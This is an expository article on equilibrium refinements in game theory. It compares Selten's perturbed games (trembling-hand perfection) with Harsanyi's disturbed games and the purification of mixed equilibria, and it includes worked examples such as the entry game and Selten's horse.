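# Harsanyi's disturbed games and Selten's perturbed games as models of imperfectly rational players

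## What is a Nash equilibrium, and why add errors to it?

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on the choices of the others. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, introduced by John Nash around 1950. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. On the usual reading, players know one another's payoffs exactly and never make mistakes. In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi relaxed the assumption about payoffs by letting each player's payoffs fluctuate slightly in a way that only that player could observe. Reinhard Selten, also an economist, introduced mistakes in 1975 by having every player take unintended actions with a small probability. Both asked which equilibria remain as these disturbances shrink to zero, and their answers often differ.

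### Strategies and best responses

A game in normal form consists of a list of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player. The payoff function assigns a number to every combination of actions, representing how much the player values the outcome. The players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. Under uncertainty, each player tries to maximize the probability-weighted average of their payoffs.

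A pure strategy is to choose one action with certainty. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as heads with probability 1/2 and tails with probability 1/2. Players randomize independently, so the probability of any combination of actions is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions. A player's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs across all combinations, weighted by the probability of each combination.

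A strategy is a best response if no other strategy open to the player has a higher expected payoff against what the others are doing. A profile, meaning one strategy per player, is a Nash equilibrium if every strategy in it is a best response to the rest. Write uᵢ(s) for player i's expected payoff under the profile s, and uᵢ(s\t) for the same player's payoff after switching alone to the strategy t. Then s is a Nash equilibrium when

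uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s\t) for every player i and every strategy t open to i.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy does at least as well as any alternative, given what the other players do. A player may therefore have other strategies that would do equally well. If each player's strategy is the only best response, the equilibrium is called strict.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize among their actions. At *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, a seminar held in the week of the 1994 Nobel prizes, the mathematician Harold Kuhn recalled that Nash completed the proof by page 6 of his 27-page doctoral thesis (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). Nash had the result fourteen months after arriving at Princeton as a graduate student.

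*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) sets out the standard argument for why rational players should end up at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a theory recommends one strategy to each player, and all the players know the theory. If the recommended profile is not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player does better by ignoring the advice, so the theory defeats itself. A sound theory must therefore recommend an equilibrium. This does not show that every equilibrium is a sound recommendation, and van Damme holds that some are not.

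Nash's thesis also contained a second interpretation of equilibrium, which Nash never published elsewhere. In this interpretation, large populations play the game repeatedly, participants learn from experience which actions give higher payoffs, and the equilibrium describes how common each action is in each population. Kuhn and colleagues stress that the participants don't have to be rational or even know the whole game.

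### A two-by-two example

A small game shows that equilibria differ in quality. The row player chooses U or D, the column player chooses L or R, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

At (U, L), the row player's payoff falls from 1 to 0 if they switch to D, and the column player loses the same amount by switching to R, so (U, L) is a strict equilibrium. At (D, R), both players receive 2. The row player still receives 2 after switching to U, as does the column player after switching to L, so (D, R) is also an equilibrium, but not a strict one.

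There is no third equilibrium. The row player is willing to mix U and D only if the column player is certain to choose R, because any chance of L makes U strictly better. But if the row player puts any weight on U, the column player strictly prefers L. Having two equilibria is unusual, since almost all normal-form games have an odd number, a result that van Damme credits to Harsanyi and two other theorists. This game is an exception because U and D give the row player exactly the same payoff against R, and L and R give the column player exactly the same payoff against D.

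The ties also make D and R weakly dominated. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse, whatever the others do, and sometimes does better. U gives the row player 1 against L, where D gives 0, and both give the same against R, so U weakly dominates D. Likewise, L weakly dominates R. (If the better strategy always did better, the dominance would be strict, and no equilibrium could include the worse one.) Because D never does better than U and does worse against L, it is a best response only if the row player is certain that the column player will choose R. Yet both players get twice as much from (D, R) as from (U, L), so it is not obvious that sensible players would avoid it.

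### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as the textbook case of matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the losing player would do better by switching. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 1/2.

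A player who shows heads with probability 0.5 has an expected payoff of 0 whatever the opponent does. If the first player shows heads with probability 0.6, an opponent who always shows tails wins 0.2 per round on average. The highest expected payoff the first player can guarantee is 0, and the second player can prevent it from being higher. This number is the value of the game, and a strategy that guarantees it is a minimax strategy.

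John von Neumann developed the theory of two-player zero-sum games in 1928, two decades before Nash. All equilibria of such a game have the same payoff, and a strategy belongs to an equilibrium if and only if it is minimax. A player can therefore choose well without predicting what the opponent will do.

Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy may not protect a player whose opponent departs from the equilibrium. In the two-by-two table above, D is an equilibrium strategy that may leave the row player with 0, while U guarantees 1.

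### Games played in sequence

Many games unfold over time, and theorists draw them as trees. At each branching point, either a player or chance makes a move, and each end point gives a payoff for every player. A player may not know exactly which point the game has reached. In a card game, for example, a player who sees only their own hand cannot tell which of the deals consistent with it occurred. An information set is a group of points that the player moving there cannot tell apart, so they must choose in the same way at all of them.

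A pure strategy in a game tree specifies an action at every one of the player's information sets, including those that play may never reach. A mixed strategy picks one pure strategy at random before the game begins. A behaviour strategy randomises separately at each information set. Kuhn proved in 1953 that players can achieve the same outcomes with mixed and behaviour strategies as long as they have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they knew or did.

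Listing all the complete plans and their payoffs turns any game tree into a normal form, so the definition of Nash equilibrium carries over unchanged. Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, credits Selten with showing that this conversion can lose strategically important information, contrary to what theorists had long assumed.

### Why would anyone randomise?

Harsanyi started from a difficulty with mixed equilibria. A player who mixes two actions in equilibrium must be indifferent between them; otherwise the player would drop the worse one. But an indifferent player has no reason to mix in the prescribed proportions, or to mix at all. In matching pennies, if the opponent shows heads half the time, always showing heads gives the same expected payoff as tossing the coin.

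The equilibrium is stranger still because each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. Suppose the first player now wins 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, while the second player's payoffs stay the same. In the new equilibrium, the first player still shows heads half the time, even though heads can now win more, because that keeps the second player indifferent. The second player now shows heads only one time in three. Van Damme remarks that the only reason to randomise is to keep the others in equilibrium, and that it is hard to see why a player would want to do that. The encyclopedia entry *Mixed Strategy* adds the practical objection that randomising takes more mental effort than settling on one action.

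At the 1994 seminar, Harsanyi said that a mixed equilibrium is "potentially unstable" because each player has infinitely many other best responses. One response is Nash's population interpretation, in which the mixture can describe a crowd of people none of whom randomises, but this does not help with two particular opponents who meet once. Harsanyi's own answer was that small private variations in payoffs make each player strictly prefer one action. The opponent cannot see these variations, so the player's choice looks to them like a mixture.

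### Absurd plans at points that play never reaches

The problem Selten studied arises in game trees. A firm is deciding whether to enter a market where another firm is established. If it stays out, it earns 1 and the established firm earns 3. If it enters, the established firm can either fight, which leaves both with 0, or give way, which leaves the entrant with 3 and the established firm with 1.

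| | Fight if entry occurs | Give way if entry occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Enter** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

In one equilibrium, the entrant enters and the established firm gives way; in another, the entrant stays out and the established firm plans to fight. In the second, the entrant gets 1 by staying out and would get 0 by entering, and the plan to fight doesn't lower the established firm's payoff because the entrant stays out. The established firm need not be certain to fight. If it plans to fight with probability q, entering gives the entrant an expected payoff of 3(1 − q), which is no better than the 1 from staying out when q is at least 2/3.

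If an entrant did arrive, however, the established firm would get 0 by carrying out its threat and 1 by giving way, so it would give way. The threat works only because nobody ever tests it. Gul illustrates the problem with two brothers. The elder has taken the younger's toy, and the younger threatens to complain to their parents, who punish both children whenever either complains. Complaining would hurt the younger brother too, so the elder keeps the toy.

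Selten's first remedy, in 1965, was to require an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the tree that forms a complete game by itself. The established firm's decision after entry is such a part, and fighting is not an equilibrium there. But a subgame has to start where the player to move knows exactly which point play has reached, and it cannot include only part of an information set. Where players are uncertain about earlier moves, a tree may have no subgame apart from the whole game, and the requirement then rules out no equilibria. Selten (1975) returned to the problem for this reason in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*. He had called the 1965 equilibria "perfect", but in the abstract he conceded that the word had been "premature", renamed them "subgame perfect", and kept "perfect" for a stricter concept based on small mistakes.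 If every action happens with some small probability, play can reach every point of the tree, so what a player plans to do at any point can affect the expected payoffs.

Both difficulties come from the weak inequality in Nash's definition, which allows ties. Players are indifferent between the actions they mix, and between plans they will never have to carry out. The pair (D, R) in the two-by-two game has the same flaw even without a game tree, since the column player loses nothing by choosing R only as long as the row player never chooses U. In the entry game, too, giving way weakly dominates fighting. A little noise can break these ties, and the result depends on where the noise is added.

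### Two papers, two words

Harsanyi, born in Budapest in 1920, was by then best known for a general theory of games in which players hold private information. Selten, born in Breslau (now Wrocław), first came across game theory in *Fortune* magazine in the late 1940s, according to Econlib. The two met at a small workshop in Jerusalem in 1965 and worked together from then on, according to MacTutor's *Reinhard Selten*. They shared the 1994 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics with Nash.

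Their papers on noise both appeared in the *International Journal of Game Theory*, Harsanyi's in 1973 and Selten's in 1975, after a 1974 Bielefeld working paper. In his paper, Harsanyi thanks Selten for suggesting its first theorem and for many discussions. So the two knew each other's thinking well and did not belong to rival schools.

In Harsanyi's *disturbed* games, the payoffs receive small random shocks. Selten's *perturbed* games leave the payoffs unchanged but require every action to be played with at least a small probability. Later writers have not kept to this distinction. van Damme uses "perturbed" for both constructions in the same chapter, the entry on purification in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) uses it for Harsanyi's, and Dilmé (2025) writes of "perturbed payoffs" in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*. Readers therefore have to check whether "perturbed"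 means a change to the payoffs or to the probabilities of the actions.

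## How does Selten's perturbed game work?

An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect, or perfect for short, if equilibria of Selten's perturbed games approach it as the probability of forced actions goes to zero. *Approximate Truth of Perfectness* (2012), an experimental paper on Selten's concept, calls this kind of reasoning "approximate truth". A theorist solves the ordinary cases around a borderline case and treats the borderline case as their limit.

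### Minimum probabilities

Take a game in normal form and assign to every action a of every player i a small positive number ηᵢ(a), such that each player's numbers add up to less than 1. In the perturbed game, the players, actions and payoffs stay as they were, but player i may use only mixed strategies with

sᵢ(a) ≥ ηᵢ(a) for every action a.

A strategy profile is an equilibrium of the perturbed game if no player can gain by switching to another permitted strategy. A player's expected payoff is the probability-weighted average of the payoffs from their actions, so they do best by putting as much probability as the rules allow on the best actions. So in equilibrium, each player gives any action that does worse than another against the opponents' strategies exactly its minimum probability.

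A strategy profile s of the original game is a perfect equilibrium if there is a sequence of perturbed games whose minimum probabilities all go to zero, and the k-th game has an equilibrium sᵏ such that these equilibria converge to s.

Selten described the minimums as the result of mistakes. In van Damme's account of the 1975 paper, a player who is about to act suffers "momentary insanity" with a small probability ε. Some psychological mechanism, which Selten leaves unspecified, then picks the action, and every action has a positive probability σ(a) of being picked. A player who intends the strategy s therefore actually plays

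(1 − ε) s(a) + ε σ(a).

If a player lapses with probability ε = 0.02 and a random mechanism then picks evenly between two actions, each action has a probability of at least 0.01 whatever the player intends. The same game can therefore be described in terms of either mistakes or minimum probabilities. The chance of a lapse doesn't depend on the player's intended action, and lapses by different players or at different moments are independent. When they don't lapse, players optimise perfectly. They also know how often everyone errs and in which direction, an assumption that *Essays on equilibrium refinements* describes as restrictive and tries to relax.

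### The two-by-two example again

In the two-by-two game of the previous section, both players receive 1 at (U, L) and 2 at (D, R), and both profiles are Nash equilibria. Suppose the players intend (D, R) but the column player trembles to L with probability 0.01. The row player's expected payoffs are then

U: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.99

D: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.98.

The row player does better with U however small the tremble, because if the column player chooses L with probability δ, U's expected payoff is δ higher than D's. By the same reasoning, the column player does better with L. With every minimum set at 0.01, the only equilibrium of the perturbed game has the players choosing U and L with probability 0.99 each. As the minimums shrink toward zero, this equilibrium converges to (U, L). No sequence of perturbed games has equilibria that converge to (D, R), so (U, L) is perfect and (D,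 R) is not.

This leaves both players much worse off. If both kept aiming at (D, R) and trembled one time in a hundred, each would expect a payoff of about 1.98, whereas in the equilibrium of the perturbed game each expects about 1.00. The row player's only reason to leave D is a gain of 0.01. Selten's players err at random, but otherwise they pursue any gain, however small, and expect the others to do the same.

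Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, gives students a larger version of this game, in which each player has a third action that leaves both with 0 whatever the other does. If both choose it, neither can improve on 0 alone, so this is a third Nash equilibrium. It isn't perfect either, since any chance that the opponent does something else makes U or L strictly better. Trembles eliminate both the best equilibrium and the worst, leaving the one with a payoff of 1.

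### Why a perfect equilibrium always exists

Every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium. The minimum probabilities exclude part of each player's set of mixed strategies, but the remaining set is still closed, bounded and convex, so the standard proof of Nash's theorem applies and every perturbed game has an equilibrium. We can then pick one equilibrium from each of a sequence of perturbed games whose minimums shrink to zero. These equilibria may not converge, but they all lie in a closed and bounded set, so some subsequence does. Its limit is a perfect equilibrium by definition.

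The limit is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so if a player could gain by deviating from the limit, nearly the same deviation would be profitable in perturbed games with small enough minimums.

The argument depends on the game being finite, because a player cannot give every action in a continuum positive probability. Van Damme describes a two-player game in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1/2. The payoffs are continuous, but in the only equilibrium both players use weakly dominated strategies.

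### A test that avoids solving perturbed games

Anyone who applied the definition directly would have to solve a whole series of games. There is an equivalent test that is usually easier. A strategy is completely mixed if it gives every action a positive probability. A profile s is perfect if and only if some sequence of completely mixed profiles sᵏ converges to s and each player's strategy in s is a best response to every one of them:

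uᵢ(sᵏ\sᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵏ\t) for every player i, every k and every strategy t open to i.

To see why the definition implies this, take a sequence of equilibria of perturbed games that converges to s. These equilibria are completely mixed because every action has a positive minimum probability. If an action has positive probability in s, its probability eventually exceeds its minimum along the sequence. Players give more than the minimum only to best responses, so the strategies in s are best responses to every equilibrium sufficiently late in the sequence.

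To prove the converse, we start with completely mixed profiles sᵏ that pass the test and choose minimums to fit them. For each action that s never uses, we set the minimum equal to the action's probability in sᵏ. For every other action, we choose a minimum that is smaller than its probability in sᵏ and goes to zero as k grows. Then only best responses to sᵏ are played with more than their minimum probability, so sᵏ is an equilibrium of the perturbed game with these minimums.

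In the two-by-two game, every completely mixed strategy of the column player puts positive probability on L, so D is never a best response to such a strategy.

In 1978, Roger Myerson gave a third definition of a perfect profile, as the limit of completely mixed profiles in which every action that is not a best response has a probability of at most ε, with ε going to zero. His own refinement, proper equilibrium, also requires mistakes that reduce a player's payoff more to be much less likely than mistakes that reduce it less.

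### One sequence of trembles, or all of them

An equilibrium is perfect if at least one sequence of trembles supports it, even if most others do not. The following game shows how permissive this definition is.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The column player always chooses Left, which pays 1, while Middle and Right pay 0. Against Left, the row player is indifferent between Top and Bottom. If the column player trembles to Middle with probability 0.02 and to Right with probability 0.01, Top pays 0.99 and Bottom pays 0.98. If those two probabilities are swapped, Bottom is better, and if they are equal, the row player remains indifferent. So Top, Bottom and every mixture of them are perfect when paired with Left, each under suitably chosen trembles.

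Okada (1981), in *On stability of perfect equilibrium points*, introduced a stricter standard, the strictly perfect equilibrium, which must have equilibria of the perturbed games close to it for every sequence of vanishing trembles. A perfect equilibrium only has to be stable against at least one such sequence (Aliprantis and Topolyan, 2009, *Continuity and Equilibrium Stability*).

The game above has no strictly perfect equilibrium. Trembles that favour Middle lead only to Top and trembles that favour Right lead only to Bottom, so no single strategy of the row player is robust to both. Requiring robustness to every kind of mistake therefore leaves some games without a solution. In their 1988 book, Harsanyi and Selten instead fixed the trembles in advance by making all mistakes equally likely.

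In two common cases, an equilibrium survives whichever small trembles are chosen. The first is a strict equilibrium, where each player would lose a definite amount by switching and small enough trembles cannot make up for the loss. This is why (U, L) in the two-by-two game is strictly perfect. The second is an equilibrium in which the players use all their actions, because small minimum probabilities don't constrain it. In matching pennies with a minimum of 0.01 on each side of the coin, both players still show heads half the time and are still indifferent between heads and tails. Selten's trembles therefore don't resolve Harsanyi's difficulty about why anyone would randomise, which requires a different kind of noise.

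### Why subgame perfection was not enough

Selten's 1965 requirement of an equilibrium in every subgame can fail to rule out an empty threat after a small change to the previous section's entry game, following an example in van Damme's *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (1991). Suppose the entrant can enter in two ways with identical payoffs, and the established firm sees that entry has occurred but not which way the entrant chose. This changes nothing of strategic importance, but the established firm's two decision points now form one information set, so no subgame begins after entry. The equilibrium in which the entrant stays out for fear of a fight therefore meets the 1965 requirement.

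In the perturbed game, the entrant enters by mistake with some probability. The established firm then has to respond, and because giving way is more profitable than fighting, it gives way as often as the minimum probabilities allow. The entrant expects this, so it enters. This rules out the threat to fight without the need to identify a subgame.

Selten needed mistakes because a perfectly rational entrant who plans to stay out never enters, so asking what the established firm would do after entry means asking about something that cannot happen. Van Damme connects this with the analysis of counterfactuals by the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, in which we judge what would be the case if something false were true by considering the most similar situation in which it is true. Perturbed games can serve as those situations. Van Damme adds that a theorist can reach them by dropping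 either the assumption that players are perfectly rational, as Selten did, or the assumption that the model describes the game completely. The two approaches may give different answers.

### Selten's horse

The standard illustration is a three-player game called Selten's horse, after the shape of its tree. Player 1 moves first and goes across or down. If player 1 goes across, player 2 also chooses across or down. If both go across, the game ends. If either goes down, player 3 chooses left or right without knowing which of them went down. With the payoffs common in textbooks, the outcomes are as follows.

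| Course of play | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 across, 2 across | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 down, 3 left | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 down, 3 right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 across, 2 down, 3 left | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 across, 2 down, 3 right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Nash equilibria fall into two groups. In one, player 1 goes down, player 3 chooses left, and player 2, who never gets to move, plans to go across with probability at least 1/3. In the other, players 1 and 2 both go across, and player 3, who never gets to move, plans to choose left with probability at most 1/4.

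The equilibria in which player 1 goes down depend on an absurd plan by player 2. If player 2 got to move while player 3 was choosing left, going down would pay 4 and going across only 1. Subgame perfection doesn't exclude the plan, because a subgame starting at player 2's decision would contain only part of player 3's information set. The whole tree is therefore the only subgame, and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

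Trembles do exclude it. If player 1 sometimes goes across by mistake, player 2 sometimes has to move. Because player 3 is almost certain to choose left, player 2 then goes down as often as possible. Player 1 therefore expects nearly 4 from going across and nearly 3 from going down, and no longer wants to go down. This happens however the trembles vary in size, so none of these equilibria is perfect.

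Now consider the equilibrium in which players 1 and 2 go across and player 3 plans to choose right. Player 3 moves only after a mistake and must judge who made it. Suppose player 1 moves down by mistake with probability ε₁ and player 2 with probability ε₂. Choosing left adds 2ε₁ to player 3's expected payoff, and choosing right adds (1 − ε₁)ε₂. If ε₁ is 0.01 and ε₂ is 0.03, these amounts are 0.0200 and 0.0297, so right is better. Right remains better as both probabilities shrink toward zero in the same ratio, so the equilibrium is perfect.

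If both trembles are 0.01, however, left is worth 0.0200 to player 3 and right only 0.0099. Player 3 can't always choose left, because player 2 would then go down on purpose. In the equilibrium of this perturbed game, player 3 chooses left with probability exactly 1/4, which makes player 2 indifferent between down and across. Player 2 goes down about 2% of the time, which makes player 3 indifferent between left and right. As the trembles vanish, the probability that player 2 goes down also falls to zero. The limit is an equilibrium in which players 1 and 2 go across and player 3 would choose left a quarter of the time.

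Player 3's choice thus depends on which of the other two players is more likely to make a mistake, so the horse has no strictly perfect equilibrium. Yet all the sequences of trembles lead to the same observable result, in which players 1 and 2 both go across and everyone receives 1. The sequences differ only in what player 3 would do if given a move, and player 3 doesn't get one when both go across.

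### Trembles over plans and trembles at decision points

Each player in the horse moves at most once. When a player moves several times, a theorist can model a tremble as a mistake in choosing a complete plan for the game or as a mistake at a single information set. The first approach applies the definition of perfection to the normal form, where the actions are complete plans, and gives normal-form perfection. The second makes trembles independent across information sets and gives extensive-form perfection, which is what Selten meant by a perfect equilibrium of a game tree.

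To handle the second kind of tremble, Selten invented the agent normal form, which replaces each player with a team of agents, one for each of that player's information sets. Each agent chooses only the action at its own information set and receives its player's payoff. An equilibrium of a game tree is extensive-form perfect exactly when it is perfect in the agent normal form, so the existence proof carries over to trees with perfect recall. Since play reaches every subgame of the perturbed game with positive probability, every extensive-form perfect equilibrium is also subgame perfect. Selten argues in the abstract of *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that the ordinary normal form is inadequate for this purpose because one cannot detect subgame perfection in it.

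A game from van Damme's survey shows what can go wrong there. Player 1 can opt out, which gives each player a payoff of 2, or continue. After continuing, player 1 chooses t or b and player 2 simultaneously chooses l or r. Here are the payoffs for player 1's three plans, using 2 for the one payoff that van Damme leaves variable.

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **Opt out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Continue, then t** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
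| **Continue, then b** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

Once player 1 has continued, t is better than b against either reply, so player 2 should choose l, and player 1 should continue and earn 3. But opting out, with player 2 planning r, is normal-form perfect. Suppose player 1 trembles to "continue, then t" with probability 0.01 and to "continue, then b" with probability 0.02. These mistakes give player 2 an expected payoff of 0.03 from l and 0.04 from r, so r is the best response and player 1 is right to opt out. This argument fails if player 1 trembles separately at each decision point. A player 1 who continues by mistake still intends to play t at the next move and would play b only by a second mistake, so player 2 should choose l.

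According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if a surprising move was a tremble over whole plans, "all bets are off" about what the same player will do next, but if it was a slip at one decision point, the other players should still expect rational play from then on.

With separate trembles, players must allow for their own future slips, which can have odd results. In another of van Damme's examples, player 1 either hands a decision to player 2 or keeps it. Whoever decides has a good option and a bad one. The bad option gives both players 0. The good option gives player 1 a payoff of 1, and gives player 2 a payoff of 2 if player 2 chose it or 1 if player 1 did. Suppose player 2 would slip with probability 0.01 and player 1 with probability 0.02. Player 1's expected payoff is then 0.99 from handing the decision over and 0.98 from keeping it, so handing it over is extensive-form perfect.

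The equilibrium in which player 1 hands over the decision is not perfect in the normal form. The plan "keep the decision and choose well" gives player 1 a payoff of exactly 1 whatever player 2 does, and any chance of a slip by player 2 makes handing over worse. As Blume and Meier (2019) point out in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, player 1's strategy in the extensive-form perfect equilibrium is weakly dominated, which cannot happen under normal-form perfection. Van Damme responded to this problem with quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for others' future trembles but not for their own.

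Neither kind of perfection therefore implies the other. In both of these examples, at least one equilibrium satisfies both definitions, but van Damme cites a game constructed by Jean-François Mertens in which no equilibrium satisfies both. The normal form of that game has an equilibrium in dominant strategies, but this equilibrium is not perfect in the tree.

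## How does Harsanyi's disturbed game work?

Selten's trembles leave the players in matching pennies indifferent between heads and tails. Harsanyi's disturbed game removes the indifference by adding small private shocks to the payoffs. Harsanyi showed that, in almost all games, every mixed equilibrium is the limit, as the shocks shrink to zero, of opponents' beliefs about what such players will do.

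### Private shocks to the payoffs

The disturbed game starts from a normal-form game, in which player i receives uᵢ(a) when the players choose the action combination a, and a fixed small positive number e. In van Damme's presentation, the disturbed game has four steps.

1. Chance draws a list of shocks for each player, with one number xᵢ(a) for every combination of actions a.
2. Each player learns their own shocks and nobody else's.
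3. The players choose their actions at the same time.
4. Player i receives uᵢ(a) + e·xᵢ(a).

Different players' shocks are independent, and everyone knows their distributions. Each distribution has a continuous density, so no single value has positive probability, and the shocks stay within fixed bounds. The number e sets the scale of the shocks, so the payoffs approach those of the original game as e goes to zero.

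A strategy in the disturbed game is a rule that assigns an action to every list of shocks the player might see. Given what player 1 expects of the others, the expected payoffs of any two of player 1's actions differ by D + e·Z, where D comes from the original payoffs and Z from player 1's own shocks. Because the shocks are independent, player 1's draw contains no information about the others, so D does not depend on that draw. The two actions tie only if Z equals −D/e exactly, which has probability zero under a continuous density. This holds even if the actions tie in the original game, where D is 0. With finitely many actions there are finitely many pairs to compare, so a player almost never faces a tie and has no reason to randomise.

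The other players know player 1's rule but not the shocks. For them, the probability that player 1 takes a given action is the probability of drawing shocks for which the rule selects it. These probabilities add up to 1, so they have the form of a mixed strategy, although player 1 never randomizes. All the opponents hold the same beliefs about player 1 because they have the same information. The disturbed game is in equilibrium when every player's rule selects a best action for every draw, given the beliefs that the other players' rules produce. To find an equilibrium, it is enough to find a finite list of action probabilities that result when every player best responds to those same probabilities.

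### Tough or weak

Van Damme illustrates the construction with a game in which two players each choose to be tough or weak. Being weak pays 0.4 whatever the other does. Being tough pays 1 against a weak opponent and 0 against a tough one. (Van Damme leaves weak's payoff variable.)

| | Weak | Tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 1 |
| **Tough** | 1, 0.4 | 0, 0 |

The game has two strict equilibria, in each of which one player is tough and the other weak. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both players are tough with probability 0.6. If the opponent is tough with probability s, being tough has an expected payoff of 1 − s. When s is 0.6, this equals 0.4, the same as the expected payoff from being weak.

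Now let weak pay 0.4 + e·x, where x is a private shock that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. A player who expects the opponent to be tough with probability s prefers to be tough when

1 − s > 0.4 + e·x, or equivalently x < (0.6 − s)/e.

The player therefore follows a cutoff rule and is tough if the shock is low. The probability that x falls below a cutoff c is (c + 1)/2. In a symmetric equilibrium, that probability must be the same s with which we began:

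s = ½ · [(0.6 − s)/e + 1], which gives s = (0.6 + e)/(1 + 2e).

| Scale of shocks, e | What weak may pay | Player is tough if x is below | Probability of tough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.125 | 0.563 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.583 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 to 0.41 | 0.196 | 0.598 |

At e = 0.1, being tough gives a payoff of 1 − 0.583, or about 0.417. Players whose payoff from being weak is lower than that choose tough, and the rest choose weak. Only a player whose shock is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent. As e shrinks, the cutoff approaches 0.2 and the probability of tough approaches 0.6.

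This also explains the proportions, the other half of Harsanyi's difficulty. For both actions to occur, being tough must have a higher expected payoff than being weak for some players and a lower one for others. The expected payoff from being tough, 1 − s, must therefore lie between 0.4 − e and 0.4 + e, so s must be within e of 0.6. This holds for any distribution of shocks between −1 and 1. The distribution affects the cutoff, but in the limit the 60% of players with the lowest shocks are tough.

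The shocks do not have to average zero. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 14*, uses the battle of the sexes, where player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 chooses L or R. The pair (T, L) gives them payoffs of 2 and 1, (B, R) gives them 1 and 2, and the other pairs give both players 0. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 chooses T with probability 2/3 and player 2 chooses L with probability 1/3. Pei adds a private bonus between 0 and e to player 1's payoff from T, and another to player 2's payoff from L. At e = 0.1, player 1 chooses T with probability 0.644 and player 2 chooses L with probability 0.321. At e = 0.01, the probabilities are 0.664 and 0.332, closer to the mixed equilibrium.

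Player 1 plays T slightly less often, even though T now carries a bonus. Player 1's probabilities must leave player 2 indifferent at the cutoff, so T has to become less likely to offset player 2's new liking for L.

### The purification theorem

Harsanyi's theorem generalises the example. In almost all normal-form games, every equilibrium is regular. If such a game has K equilibria, then for all sufficiently small e, the disturbed game also has exactly K, counting equilibria that produce the same beliefs as one. Each equilibrium of the original game is the limit of exactly one of these as e goes to zero. The players' strategies in the disturbed games can be taken to be pure.

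An equilibrium is called purifiable if it is the limit of equilibria of disturbed games. The tough/weak game has three equilibria, and so does its disturbed version for any e below 0.4. Against an opponent who is certain to be tough, weak yields at least 0.4 − e and tough yields 0, so even a player with the lowest shock chooses weak. Against an opponent who is certain to be weak, tough yields 1, more than weak can yield under any shock. The two strict equilibria therefore remain unchanged in the disturbed game, alongside the mixed one.

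*A theory of regular Markov perfect equilibria in dynamic stochastic games* (Doraszelski and Escobar, 2010) distinguishes two properties that the theorem combines. Convergence means that if equilibria of disturbed games approach some profile as the shocks vanish, that profile is an equilibrium of the original game. This follows from the continuity of payoffs, as it does for Selten's perturbed games. Approachability means that a given equilibrium of the original game has equilibria of the disturbed games near it. This is much harder to prove, and the proof uses regularity. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) mentions equilibria in models of communication that lack approachability and vanish once the speaker's preferences are slightly uncertain.

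### What makes an equilibrium regular?

In any equilibrium, an action either has probability zero or does exactly as well as the player's strategy as a whole. Every equilibrium s therefore satisfies

sᵢ(a) · [uᵢ(s\a) − uᵢ(s)] = 0 for every player i and every action a.

One equation per player is redundant, and one probability per player follows from the others because each player's probabilities add up to 1. Dropping these leaves as many equations as unknowns. The Jacobian is the table of these equations' partial derivatives, which measure how much each left-hand side changes when one of the probabilities changes slightly. An equilibrium is regular if this table is nonsingular, meaning its determinant is not zero.

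In the tough/weak game, let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 are tough. The equations reduce to

p(1 − p)(0.6 − q) = 0 and q(1 − q)(0.6 − p) = 0.

At the mixed equilibrium, where p and q are both 0.6, a small change in p has no effect on the first expression, and a small change in q changes it at a rate of −0.24. The same is true of the second expression with p and q swapped. The determinant is 0 × 0 − (−0.24) × (−0.24) = −0.0576, which is nonzero, so the equilibrium is regular. At each of the two strict equilibria the determinant is 0.24, so they are regular too. Solving the equations is necessary for an equilibrium but not sufficient, because they also hold when both players are certain to be tough, which is not an equilibrium.

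The pair (D, R) in the earlier two-by-two game fails the test because its ties make all four partial derivatives zero there. If the row player gets 2.01 instead of 2 from (U, R), U is always strictly better than D, and the equilibrium at (D, R) disappears without leaving another nearby. When payoffs change slightly, a regular equilibrium instead moves slightly and smoothly, and no second equilibrium appears beside it.

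Van Damme notes that every strict equilibrium is regular and that every regular equilibrium is quasi-strict, which means that each player gives positive probability to all their best responses. For an action that a player never uses, the amount by which its payoff falls short of the equilibrium payoff is one of the Jacobian's eigenvalues. If the action is just as good, that eigenvalue and the determinant are both zero, so the equilibrium is not regular.

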